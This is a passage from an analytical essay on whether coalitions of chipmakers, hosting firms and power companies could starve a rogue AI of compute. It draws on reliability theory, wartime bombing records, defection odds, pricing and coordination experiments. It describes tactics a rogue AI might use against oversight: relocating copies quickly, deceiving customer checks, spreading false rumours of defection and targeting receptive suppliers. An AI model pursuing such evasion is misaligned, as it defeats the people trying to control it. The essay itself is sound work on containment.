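When the AI's threshold is 10,000 chips, it matters a great deal which firm defects. One firm with 20,000 chips can bring the AI up to the threshold alone, but nine of the small firms together cannot. If nine have already defected, the tenth small firm is also decisive, although it has only about a thousandth of all the chips, because the ten together have exactly 10,000.

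At a threshold of 500,000 chips, the coalition can survive 17 defections if the three largest firms refuse to supply the AI. It also survives any two defections if everyone else refuses, since even two of the largest firms can offer only 400,000 chips between them. Defeating the coalition therefore takes three defectors if they are the largest firms, but can take as many as 18 if most are smaller firms.

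At least three firms must refuse, and if only three do, a single defection ends the cutoff. If all four of the largest firms refuse, any one of them can defect and the AI still gets only 330,000 chips. This is because the four firms contain four groups of three, and each group is a complete cut. *Efficient multicut enumeration* (2017) studies this kind of redundancy, in which several cuts are in force at once. A coalition would be wise to recruit more members than the minimum in the table.

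The sizes of the firms matter as much as their number. If the same 930,000 chips were spread evenly, each firm would have 46,500. An AI that needed 500,000 would have to win over 11 firms, and the coalition would need ten refusals to stop it instead of three. This is what engineers call a k-out-of-n system, one that fails once a certain number of its identical parts have failed. At this level of need, an even spread makes a coalition harder to assemble, because more firms have to join. But it also makes the coalition harder to break, because the AI can no longer succeed by winning over three big firms. At 10,000 chips, an even spread is worse for the coalition, because every firm could meet the need alone and all 20 would have to refuse.

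### Adding chipmakers and power companies

Suppose there are also three chipmakers, any of which could fill the AI's whole order, and 200 power companies that can each spare 100 megawatts. The hosting firms' halls are empty, so nobody has any chips until a chipmaker delivers them. The table shows how many refusals it takes to cut off each input when every supplier of the other inputs is willing to serve the AI.

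| Chips the AI needs | Power it needs | Hosting firms that must refuse, of 20 | Power companies that must refuse, of 200 | Chipmakers that must refuse, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 MW | 20 | 200 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 20 MW | 11 | 200 | 3 |
| 500,000 | 1,000 MW | 3 | 191 | 3 |

If all three chipmakers refuse to supply the AI, it has no chips. All 20 hosting firms and all 200 power companies could then defect without helping it, because space and electricity are useless to it without chips. The chipmakers must be unanimous, since any one of them could meet the AI's need alone, but agreement among three firms is a much more modest requirement than agreement among all 223.

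The table makes electricity look harder to cut off than it is, because it treats power as a common pool. In the table, ten of the 200 companies could supply the AI even at 500,000 chips, so 191 would have to refuse. But a data centre gets its grid power through particular lines, and a company on the other side of the world can't deliver to it. If the coalition knows which building the AI is in, and the building has no generators, the local utility may be able to cut the power on its own. All 200 companies matter if the AI can move to any of their territories before the power is cut.

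Counting suppliers may also exaggerate the number of separate decisions. NASA warns that redundant parts of the same type can fail together, as when one manufacturing defect disables a whole set of identical valves. An AI with 20 possible hosts has the same weakness if one government can order all 20 to refuse. The coalition is vulnerable too, because all 20 refusals may lapse if the order does. Cutting off two inputs through two unrelated authorities protects the coalition better than adding more firms under the same authority.

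### What stocks do to a cut

The chipmakers' refusal is so effective in this example because the halls are empty. If the halls still held the 930,000 chips, a refusal by all three chipmakers would take nothing away from the AI on the day it began. If all the hosting firms defected, the AI could use all of those chips and would lose them only as they wore out.

If the AI lost between a seventh and a fifth of the original number of these chips each year, as Heninger estimates, it would have fewer than 500,000 left after about 2.3 to 3.2 years. It would take between five and seven years to fall below 10,000, and barely any longer to fall below 100. So the same refusal can end large-scale operation fairly soon and still leave a small AI running for most of a decade.

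Records from older machines suggest that the wait could be much longer. The most detailed come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses the first failures of 19,319 of its GPUs and counts 1,127 of one type and 3,093 of another, or about 22% of the units in total. Some of those GPUs may have gone back into service, as the paper notes that a unit could fail more than once. Goedecke's blog post on the same records, *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reports that over 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled part of Titan's cabinets survived for three years. Over 90% of those in the coolest positions there survived for six years, as did over 60% of those in the warmest. If 60% of the model's 930,000 chips lasted six years, the AI would have 558,000 left, still above its highest threshold.

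Goedecke also mentions that Google has reported running eight-year-old chips at full load, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chips, which date from 2020. Newer chips draw more power and may wear out faster, so Titan is not a reliable guide to how long they will last. Still, a coalition that relied on wear alone should plan to wait many years.

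Chips stop being useful for some purposes long before they break. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the announcement of the last leading model trained on it, across the five designs it studied from Nvidia's V100 onwards. A chip embargo would therefore hinder an AI trying to keep up with the best systems elsewhere sooner than one trying only to keep running. Old chips also use more electricity for the same work, so cutting off the supply of new chips can make power scarce too. By the figures Goedecke quotes, Nvidia's B100 draws twice the power of an A100 and does five times as much work, so an AI confined to A100s would need two and a half times the power to do the same work.

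Commercial owners often retire chips when running them becomes unprofitable. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that a chip loses nearly all its value once its electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output. A rogue AI with money from elsewhere might run such chips at a loss. It might also find them easier to obtain, because their owners would have little other use for them.

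A refusal that would fall short on its own can succeed when combined with a slow cut. Suppose only two of the four largest hosting firms refuse. The others offer 530,000 chips, so the refusal fails against an AI that needs 500,000. But if the chipmakers also refuse, the AI would lose its 30,000 spare chips in about three and a half to five months at Heninger's rates. Neither group's refusal alone would leave the AI short of chips that soon.

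### Ball bearings and oil

The Allied air forces tried to stop the German war economy by cutting off single inputs, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) examined German factories and records afterwards to find out what had worked. A coalition would withhold supplies rather than destroy them, but stocks and substitutes matter in both cases.

The Survey found no evidence that the attacks on Germany's ball-bearing plants had any measurable effect on essential war production. Bearings had looked like an ideal target because German war production depended on them and about half came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. The first raid, in August 1943, reduced output there to 35% of its earlier level by September. But the Germans drew on large stocks, redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearing, and dispersed production. The attackers lost so many aircraft in a second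 raid that they stayed away for four months.

Germany also got bearings from Swedish companies. Golson (2012), in *Did Swedish ball bearings keep the Second World War going?*, puts their share at about 58% of German supplies, but most of this came from subsidiaries, including those inside Germany. Direct exports from Sweden were only about 10% of German supplies, and Golson concludes that Sweden would have had difficulty withholding the rest. A model of refusals should count only what each supplier can withhold. A cloud company that joins a coalition may be unable to withhold the capacity of its data centres in a country whose government has not joined.

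The attack on oil went much better. Germany's synthetic fuel plants were making 316,000 tons a month when the raids began in May 1944, but by September output had fallen to 17,000 tons. Germany used more oil than it produced from May onwards, and within six months its stocks were almost gone. When the Germans attacked in the Ardennes that December, they were short of fuel and counted on capturing some. Early in 1945, 1,200 tanks massed on the Vistula could not move for lack of gasoline, and the Russians overran them.

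Oil differed from bearings in ways that the number of suppliers does not capture. Oil stocks were smaller, the plants were too complex to break up and disperse easily, and the Allies kept bombing them. The largest plant, Leuna, was partly working again about ten days after the first raid, and it took 22 attacks over a year to hold its average output to 9% of capacity. A coalition likewise has to keep refusing to supply the AI for as long as the AI can find replacements.

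On this evidence, a coalition shouldn't choose an input just because few firms make it. Chips resemble bearings in having concentrated production and a large stock in use, though improvising a chip factory would be far harder than dispersing a bearing plant. Electricity has almost no stock, and the Survey concluded that the Allies were wrong not to target it. The German grid was precarious throughout the war, and destroying 45 large power stations would have removed almost 40% of its capacity, but the Allies had assumed that it could replace losses in one area with power from another. As outsiders, they misjudged which input's loss would most damage the economy, and a coalition facing an AI might make the same mistake.

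### A defector that supplies everything

So far each defector has supplied only part of what the AI needs. Suppose one of the four largest hosting firms also owns generators that can power all its 200,000 chips. If it defects, the AI can have 200 units each of chips, space and power. It can then keep 200,000 chips running even if the other 222 companies (the three chipmakers, the 200 power companies and the other 19 hosting firms) all refuse. When each defector in this imaginary world supplied only part of what the AI needs, three refusers could stop the AI even if the other 220 companies defected.

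In reliability theory, this firm is a path set with one member, so any successful coalition must include it. The coalition loses its main advantage, the freedom to choose which input to cut, because this firm can supply all of them.

Firms of roughly this kind now exist. SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, runs a data centre in Memphis called Colossus 2. The grid could not deliver enough power in time, so the company installed portable gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney) reports that regulators had counted 69 turbines by July 2026, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. At the model's 2 kilowatts per chip, that would run nearly 890,000 chips. *Elon Musk spent estimated $1 billion on an energy company* (Morales, 2026) reports that Musk has also bought a company with over a gigawatt of trailer-mounted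 turbines. Nothing suggests that SpaceXAI would knowingly serve a rogue AI, but its equipment shows that one company can assemble most of the inputs.

More companies are likely to do the same. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that developers are planning their own gas plants because of delays in connecting to the grid, and warns that plants meant to be temporary may keep running. Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect on-site power to supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028. A utility alone cannot shut down these sites. Some sites will have both on-site and grid power. Musk said in late November that Colossus 2 would get almost another gigawatt from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, but according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), the authority has given no figure or date.

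This kind of self-sufficiency has limits. Gas turbines need gas, so the fuel supplier replaces the power company in the model, and there may be only one pipeline to close. The site also has to buy new chips from someone else for the AI to grow. And the defector can supply only the chips it has, so an AI that needed 500,000 would still be 300,000 short.

A site that needs no outside help to run is also conspicuous, and a government could seize it or order it to close, but it might not want to. When the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over the Mississippi turbines, which were running without air permits, the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. Gaffney reports that the department argued that shutting off the power for Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. That dispute was about pollution, and a government that knew a rogue AI was inside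 might well argue for cutting the power. But by then the government might depend on the site for other work.

### Spare capacity, moving, detection and efficiency

The hosting firms in the example can offer the AI every chip they own. A real defector would have to turn away some customers to make room, which costs money and attracts attention. If each firm could spare only a tenth of its chips, the AI could get at most 93,000, so an AI that needed 500,000 would fail even if no firm refused. Stopping an AI that needed 10,000 would take refusals from six firms instead of eleven: the four largest and two of the middle-sized ones.

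Spare capacity can also help the party under attack. Bombers hit every known German aircraft plant in early 1944, yet the German air force accepted 39,807 planes that year, against 15,596 in 1942. The Survey attributed part of the recovery to idle factory capacity. A coalition that counts only what suppliers sell today could underestimate how much they could sell.

In the model, the AI can also combine chips from any number of firms without losing any computing power. That is reasonable for an AI running many separate copies, each of which fits on a few machines. But it overstates the capacity of an AI whose chips must exchange data constantly, as in most large training runs, because 9,000 chips spread over nine firms are then less useful than 9,000 in one hall. Engineers have more realistic models for such cases. *Assessing the reliability of multistate flow networks considering distance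 constraints* (2023), for example, analyzes whether a network can carry a required flow when each link has a limited capacity and the routes can't exceed a certain length.

An AI can move much faster than its hardware. Copying a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take about 13 minutes. Chips have to travel by truck or plane, and a new data hall takes far longer to build. An AI that loses its host can therefore move quickly to another that already has chips, which is one more reason why installed chips are worth more to it than promises of new ones.

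All the figures so far assume that suppliers know who their customer is, but the AI can also use chips from suppliers that don't. If it needs only 100 chips, a coalition of all 20 firms fails when one of them overlooks a small customer with a plausible name. If it needs 500,000, such oversights matter much less, because the AI would have to deceive at least two of the largest firms about orders that take up most or all of their capacity.

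Lastly, a coalition that has held for years could fail without any new defectors, because the number of firms that must refuse may rise. In the model, the efficiency gains that Cotra expects would reduce the number of chips an AI needs for the same work. If an AI that needed 500,000 chips learns to manage with 250,000, refusals by three of the four largest firms no longer stop it, because the remaining firms can offer 330,000. All four must then refuse. After a fifty-fold improvement, the AI needs only 10,000 chips, and at least eleven firms must refuse to stop it.

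## The chance and the price of a single defection

Supply quantities determine how many defectors are needed to defeat a coalition. Whether that many suppliers defect depends on how likely each one is to do so and how much the AI will pay.

### How the risk grows with numbers

The coalition is most exposed when any one supplier could meet the AI's whole need. If each of n suppliers defects with probability p, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them refuse is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one defection is therefore

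1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each supplier independently has a 2% chance of defecting. The chance that at least one defects is then about 6% with 3 suppliers, 33% with 20 and 98% with 200. To hold that risk to 5% with 200 suppliers, each supplier's chance of defecting has to be about 0.026%, or roughly one in 3,900.

These figures depend on the period p covers. If 2% is the chance that a supplier defects in a given year, the chance of at least one defection over ten years is about 45% even with only three suppliers. A coalition waiting for an AI's chips to wear out might need to hold together for that long.

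Real suppliers would also differ in reliability, and the least reliable matter most. If 199 suppliers each have a 0.01% chance of defecting and the last has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one defects is 51%. Making the other 199 perfectly reliable would only reduce it to 50%.

The risk falls steeply when the AI needs several defectors. In the imaginary market of 20 hosting firms, an AI that needs 500,000 chips has to win over three of the four largest firms, or two of them and at least five middle-sized ones. If each firm has a 2% chance of defecting, the AI has about one chance in 32,000 of getting enough chips. An AI small enough for any one of the 20 firms to host has a 33% chance.

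### When decisions are linked

Suppliers live under the same laws and read the same news, so their decisions won't be independent. If each of n suppliers has a probability p of defecting, the chance of at least one defection is between p and np, however their decisions are correlated. For 20 suppliers at 2% each, the range is 2% to 40%. The chance would be 33% if their decisions were independent, so correlation could raise the risk a little or lower it a lot.

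A shared law can bring the risk close to the bottom of that range. Suppose one government orders all 20 firms to refuse to sell, and they all obey unless the order lapses, which has a 2% chance of happening. If they would all then sell, each firm still has a 2% chance of defecting, but the chance of at least one defection is also 2%. The same law raises the risk for a coalition that could have survived a few defections. The AI that needs 500,000 chips now has a 2% chance of getting them, over 600 times its chance when the firms decided independently.

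Shared information has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that convincing evidence of the danger reaches every supplier and nobody sells. Otherwise, each supplier has a 4% chance of defecting. The average is still 2%, but the chance of a defection among 200 suppliers is about 50%, instead of 98% if they decided independently. If false reassurance reached every supplier and raised each one's chance of defecting from 2% to 4%, the chance of a defection among 20 suppliers would rise from 33% to 56%.

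Firms may also supply the AI unwittingly, because it has deceived them, rather than by defecting. If all 20 firms use the same service to check their customers' identities, the AI has only one check to beat, but a false identity that passes it will work at every firm. If each firm runs its own check, the AI has 20 chances to find a careless firm, but each success gains it only one host. Under either arrangement, checks will probably fail more often against the AI than with ordinary customers, because the AI can look for flaws and try again.

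### The unilateralist's curse

Some suppliers may defect with good intentions, because they think the AI is harmless or believe that hosting it under supervision is safer than leaving it to criminals. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why such a mistake becomes likely when many parties can each act alone.

In their model, N agents consider an action whose true value to everyone is V*. They all want what is best for everyone, but each sees only an estimate, which is V* plus a random error. An agent acts if its estimate is positive. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. If V* is negative, the chance that a given agent wrongly acts is

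p = 1 − F(−V*)

and the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − F(−V*)^N. This is the earlier formula with an explanation of where p comes from. The errors are as likely to be too low as too high, so the group's average estimate may be quite accurate. But the most optimistic agent decides what happens, and the larger the group, the further its highest estimate tends to be above the truth.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and V* is −1, each agent has a 16% chance of wrongly acting. The chance that at least one agent acts is then about 50% with four agents and 97% with 20. If V* is −3, that chance is under 3% with 20 agents and 24% with 200. So the curse is weaker when the harm is large compared with the spread of opinion. An AI that had already killed people would find fewer well-meaning hosts than one whose danger was still debated.

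The paper cites the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia as a historical case. Many people could have released them, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Bostrom and colleagues also apply the model to joint efforts that any one party can spoil. In their Norse example, the god Baldr may leave the underworld only if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. A coalition that needs every supplier to refuse can likewise fail if one supplier defects.

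Their remedy is a principle of conformity, under which anyone able to act alone should become less ready to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. One way to apply it is to pool evidence and arguments before anyone acts. But this takes time, the parties may not know who the others are, and some information is dangerous to share. People also often still disagree after seeing the same facts.

An agent can also correct for the curse privately, by asking what the action is probably worth if its own estimate is the highest in the group. Careful bidders at auctions lower their bids for the same reason. In one version of the model, an agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four. According to the paper, people probably can't do such calculations in practice. They would also normally need to know roughly how many others could act.

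The agents can instead leave the decision to a vote, an institution or, as the paper half-seriously suggests, the tallest person in the group. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference could discuss its safety. But an institution can restrain only the agents under its authority. If each country sets its own laws, the curse reappears between countries, because the most optimistic government is the most likely to permit the action. Replacing 200 independent firms with 20 independent governments, each with a 2% chance of allowing a sale, would cut the risk from 98% to 33%, which is still high.

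*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay replying to the paper by Bostrom and colleagues, criticises the principle of conformity and emphasises the paper's concession that history does not clearly favour it. Bostrom and colleagues themselves cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most of the others with access would presumably have voted against it. They suggest that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. Hosting a rogue AI is in any case a poor case for acting alone, since a supplier can reverse a refusal but may not be able to undo helping the AI to spread.

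The model may still underestimate the chance of a defection, because it treats errors as random. A rogue AI could tailor its case to each of many suppliers and concentrate on whoever seemed most receptive. The principle of conformity also would not stop a supplier that accepts the danger is real but sells anyway for the money.

### What competition does to the price

How much money such a supplier can get depends on who else is selling. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks whether an AI's need for human help will keep it on good terms with people. Proposition 8 of the paper concerns an input the AI can buy from any of several identical human groups.

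Each group names the payoff it requires, and the AI, which doesn't care about people's welfare, buys from a group that asks the least. The others get their fallback, which is what a group has if it makes no deal. If the winner got more than its fallback, any other group could have asked for slightly less than the winner, made the sale and been better off. The bidding therefore stops only when the winner gets no more than its fallback. This is true however badly the AI needs the input, even with only two groups.

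If the groups differ only in their fallbacks, the winner gets at most the second-lowest fallback. For example, if the fallbacks are 10, 12 and 20, the AI never has to pay more than 12. Mohseni also assumes that each group's fallback is worse than what it had before the AI existed, because a powerful AI can fight people or outbid them for land and energy. A group could therefore sell the AI an essential supply and still end up poorer than if the AI had never existed.

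Mohseni concludes that leverage requires a chokepoint. The leverage belongs to a supplier that nobody can undercut, or to a coalition that jointly controls the input. On this view, restrictions on chips and data centres give leverage over AI only to the people who control the restrictions.

The proof assumes that any group can fill the whole order, that the groups cannot fix prices together, and that a sale to the AI does the seller no harm. The last assumption matters most here. A group that wanted to refuse could only name an impossibly high price, and the next group would undercut it. So the proof assumes that somebody will sell, and shows how little the AI then has to pay. In an open market, a defector gains almost nothing by selling, so even a mild scruple might stop it.

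### The last seller's reward

When only some firms refuse to host a rogue AI, they remove the competition that keeps the price low. Suppose five firms, A to E, could each host an AI that will pay up to $100 million. Ignoring any harm from the AI, A would break even at a price of $10 million, B at $12 million, C at $20 million, D at $35 million and E at $60 million. Each firm also expects to lose $40 million if any of them hosts the AI. The table shows how A's position changes as the others refuse, in millions of dollars.

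| Firms refusing | Highest price A can charge | A's gain from the sale | Loss A would avoid by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| B and C | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| B, C and D | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| B, C, D and E | 100 | 90 | 40 |

If any other firm is willing to sell, A loses its 40 whatever it does, so even a gain of 2 is worth taking. If all the others refuse, A can prevent the loss by refusing too, but selling would then gain it 90. It will refuse on these grounds only if it expects to lose more than 90 by selling.

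Every member of a complete coalition is in a similar position, since each would be the AI's only seller if it defected. B could gain 88, and even E, the least efficient supplier, could gain 40. A planner who asks whether suppliers have more to gain than to lose should therefore use the price the AI would pay a sole seller, which may be many times the market price.

The order in which suppliers refuse also matters. If C, D and E refuse first, A still can't charge more than 12, because B would undercut it. The coalition raises the price only when it recruits the seller's closest competitor.

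But the high price may not last. Once A has sold, the others can no longer prevent the harm by refusing, and B might offer to take over the contract for 13. If A foresees this, it should expect to make much less than 90. It can count on the full amount only if the AI pays in advance or something such as a law keeps the other firms out.

Laws have kept many sellers out of the Russian market since 2022, and prices there have risen. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) covers 50 types of goods, including computer chips and machine tools, that matter to Russia's war effort and that the EU, the United States, Japan and others restrict. China's share of Russia's imports of these goods has risen from 25–30% before the war to around 75–85% now. By 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid.

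These figures are descriptive, and Risinger and Hilgenstock caution that such estimates depend heavily on method. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, and its premium across all suppliers stayed below 50% for most of the war. But other research has also found large price increases. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) reports a Bank of Finland study that found the prices of controlled Chinese goods rose 87% for Russia between 2021 and 2024, and 9% for similar goods shipped elsewhere. CEPII's *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (2025) attributes the general rise in Russia's import prices mainly to exporters' wider profit margins.

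The Russian case also shows that high prices can help a coalition, since the total value of Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half for a long time. A rogue AI on a fixed budget would likewise get less from each defector. If it could offer technology that a government badly wants, as in Shulman's scenario, price would be less of an obstacle.

Others could also pay the last seller to refuse. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) shows that when a sale would harm others by much more than any buyer would pay, the seller earns the most by keeping the goods and collecting payments for not selling. In the example, A would want at least 50 on top of the 40 it saves by refusing. The other four firms would together lose 160 if A sold, so they could afford to pay it that much.

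But B could then threaten to sell unless it got 48, C unless it got 40, and D unless it got 25. Together with A's 50, that comes to 163, which the five firms can't raise by paying one another. The money would have to come from outside, perhaps from governments acting for everyone else the AI might harm. Each new potential seller would increase the total.

### Knowing that one's choice decides

The last seller's position is profitable but uncomfortable, because it can't tell itself that the AI would have found another host anyway. This may do a lot to discourage it from selling.

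Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested the effect with 252 people, mostly students. Some decided alone whether to take €10 and have a mouse killed, or take nothing and let it live. Others chose at the same time in groups of eight, and if even one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have been gassed, as the participants learned afterwards.)

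A significantly larger share of people took the money in the groups, even though a decisive choice there would kill eight mice instead of one. People were more willing to kill when they thought their own choice was less likely to matter. All 16 groups lost their mice.

A second experiment replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with cancer, and in one version the participants chose in turn. Those who learned that someone before them had taken the money almost always took it too. Falk and colleagues use the term "replacement logic" for the way people excuse their actions by saying that others would do the same anyway. They compare it to corruption, where a citizen offering a bribe needs only one official to accept, and officials who suspect their colleagues of being corrupt may as well take the bribe themselves.

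These results suggest that a coalition should let its members see that the others are refusing, and that the AI would benefit from persuading each supplier that another has already sold, since even a false rumour of a defection could cause a real one. But a member that sees the others refusing also knows that it could charge whatever the AI can afford. The experiments kept the payment at €10, so they don't show how well a sense of responsibility holds up as the price rises. In the hosting example, A's conscience, or the penalty it feared, would have to be worth at least another $50 million to it.

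### A contest on many fronts

The AI could pressure all the suppliers at once, rather than wait for one to come forward, while the coalition tries to keep each of them from defecting. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, study a contest of this kind, in which a defender has to hold every front and an attacker has to win only one.

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010) give the full equilibrium in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*. The defender values holding all n fronts at v_D, and the attacker values breaking through at v_A. Each side's chance of winning a front is its share of the total effort put into that front, and neither side recovers its effort if it loses.

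If v_D is at least (n − 1) times v_A, the defender puts the same effort into every front. The equilibrium efforts imply that it holds them all with probability

(v_D / (v_A + v_D))ⁿ

If v_D is smaller than that, the defender defends the fronts with probability v_D / ((n − 1)v_A) and otherwise gives up without a fight. On average, it gains nothing from the contest. Defending takes a lot of effort because the defender has to protect every front, and losing any one of them makes the effort on the others worthless. Clark and Konrad find that even an advantage on each front does not save the defender if there are enough fronts.

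If the coalition and the AI have equal amounts at stake, the coalition holds out about 15% of the time with 3 suppliers, 2% with 20 and 0.2% with 200. To have a 90% chance of holding all 20 suppliers, the coalition would need to value success about 190 times as much as the AI does.

*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) describes a version in which each side has a fixed average budget and the larger effort on a front always wins. With n fronts and equal budgets, the defender's chance of winning is 1/(2n), or 2.5% for 20 fronts. The defender needs n times the attacker's budget to get even odds. The attacker's best strategy is to put all its effort into one front chosen at random, which forces the defender to cover every front.

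People tend to attack a single target even when, in theory, they should spread their effort. Kovenock and colleagues tested both versions with four targets on 96 students, each of whom played only one version. When the larger effort always won, attackers went for at most one target over 80% of the time, as predicted. When effort only improved the odds, they should have attacked all four equally, but they still chose a single target almost 45% of the time.

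These models are probably too bleak for a coalition of suppliers, because suppliers, unlike fronts, have preferences. A supplier that already expects to lose more by defecting than the AI can offer will refuse without any help from the coalition. A coalition of 200 with five waverers therefore has only five fronts to defend, though it may have to guard all 200 if it doesn't know who the waverers are. The coalition's odds also improve if the AI needs several defectors, because the AI then has to win on several fronts and can't concentrate everything on one.

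## Laboratory games in which the lowest contribution decides

Suppliers who would all prefer to refuse a rogue AI may still sell to it if they doubt one another. Economists have studied how often such doubt prevents cooperation by using the minimum-effort game, in which each player chooses a level of effort and everyone's reward depends on the lowest level chosen. The players are mostly students playing for small sums. Nobody bribes them, so any collapse in effort is due to mistrust alone.

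### One game with seven stable outcomes

The standard version comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and earns, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (the lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (the player's own number)

| Lowest number in the group | Player's own number is 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
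|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | – | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 6 | – | – | – | – | – | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 7 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1.30 |

If everyone picks 7, each player earns $1.30. A player who drops to 6 saves 10 cents on effort but loses 20 cents because the minimum falls, so nobody has a reason to switch. If everyone picks 1, each player earns 70 cents. A player who then goes up to 2 spends 10 cents more and gains nothing, because the minimum is still 1. The same reasoning applies to the numbers in between, so every outcome in which all the players pick the same number is a Nash equilibrium. They would all be best off at 7, and economists call it coordination failure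 when a group settles on a lower number.

Picking 7 is risky because it earns only 10 cents if even one other player picks 1. A player who expects everyone to pick either 7 or 1 should pick 7 only if there is a better than even chance that all the others will too. (This is the earlier condition that p must exceed g/h, with g at 60 cents and h at $1.20.) In a pair, that means being just over 50% sure of the other player, while in a group of 16 whose members decide independently, it means being over 95% sure of each of the other 15. Economists call this doubt about what others will do strategic uncertainty, and Crawford (1991) concludes in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* that it seems to have driven the laboratory results.

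### Large groups, pairs and trios

In the main experiment by van Huyck and colleagues, seven groups of 14 to 16 people played for ten rounds. From the fourth round on, the minimum in every group was 1. Pairs who stayed together did far better, with 12 of 14 reaching a minimum of 7. People who got a new partner at random each round were less successful.

In four sessions with large groups, the experimenters then made effort free for a while, and the groups quickly reached 7. When effort cost money again, it fell much as before. A coalition that compensated its members for lost sales should therefore not expect them to keep refusing to sell after the payments stop.

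*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects the results of several such experiments. The table shows the minimum in the fifth round.

| Players in the group | Number of groups | Minimum of 7 | Minimum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Much of the loss of coordination occurs when a group grows from two players to three. That is discouraging for a coalition that hopes to rely on three chipmakers, though real companies, unlike these players, could talk to each other.

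Very few people can start a collapse. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, had three groups of 24 play the game for 30 rounds. In the first round, 44% of the players picked 7 and only five of the 72 players (7%) picked 1. But each group had at least one of those five, so the minimum was 1 in all three, and it stayed there to the end. From round 13 on, at least 90% of players chose 1 or 2.

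So when one player contributes little, the others' extra effort is wasted at first, and then they stop, with good reason, because effort above the minimum earns nothing in this game. As with weaker-link goods, members of a coalition would have less reason to give up if the defector could meet only part of the AI's need.

*When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), describes a game in which the median choice of nine players decides the outcome, so a few low choices need not drag it down. Groups tended to stay near their first median rather than fall to the lowest choice. The comparison with lowest-choice games is imperfect, because this game also had much steeper penalties for choosing far from the median. A cleaner experiment used groups of five and seven, and let either the second-lowest or the fourth-lowest choice decide. People's first choices depended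 more on which rule applied than on group size. For a coalition, being able to survive a few defections may therefore matter more than being small.

### Moving in turn

Harrison and Hirshleifer compared the summation, weakest-link and best-shot rules. They had players move in turn under each rule, which strongly confirmed Hirshleifer's predictions about free riding. They also tested each rule with sealed choices submitted at the same time, but players then got only part of the way to the best outcome.

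The difference makes sense if doubt holds people back, because players who move in turn can see what others have done, as Ben could see Ana's wall. But Harrison and Hirshleifer's success came with very small groups. In larger groups, a single visible first move still leaves the other players guessing about each other.

Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015), in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, tested leaders in a harsher version of the game, where the rewards for coordinating were low relative to the cost of effort. A randomly chosen leader either moved first or suggested an effort level. Without a leader, groups converged on the lowest effort. With either kind of leader, about 30–40% of groups avoided this. When groups already at the lowest effort were given a leader, their effort rose briefly and then fell back.

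Dong and colleagues also asked followers how they would respond to every number the leader might choose. A sizable minority would have picked the lowest effort regardless, and one such person makes everyone else's effort pointless. Some leaders were also afraid to pick a high number, even after recommending one, but the followers' answers show that bolder leaders would not have earned more. A government that set an example by ordering its own companies to refuse to supply a rogue AI might achieve little if even one foreign supplier did not follow.

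Having all players move in sequence seems to work better, since it made high effort more likely in an experiment that Dong and colleagues cite. A coalition could imitate this by having suppliers commit publicly one after another, although the last supplier would then know that it was the AI's only possible seller.

### Starting small

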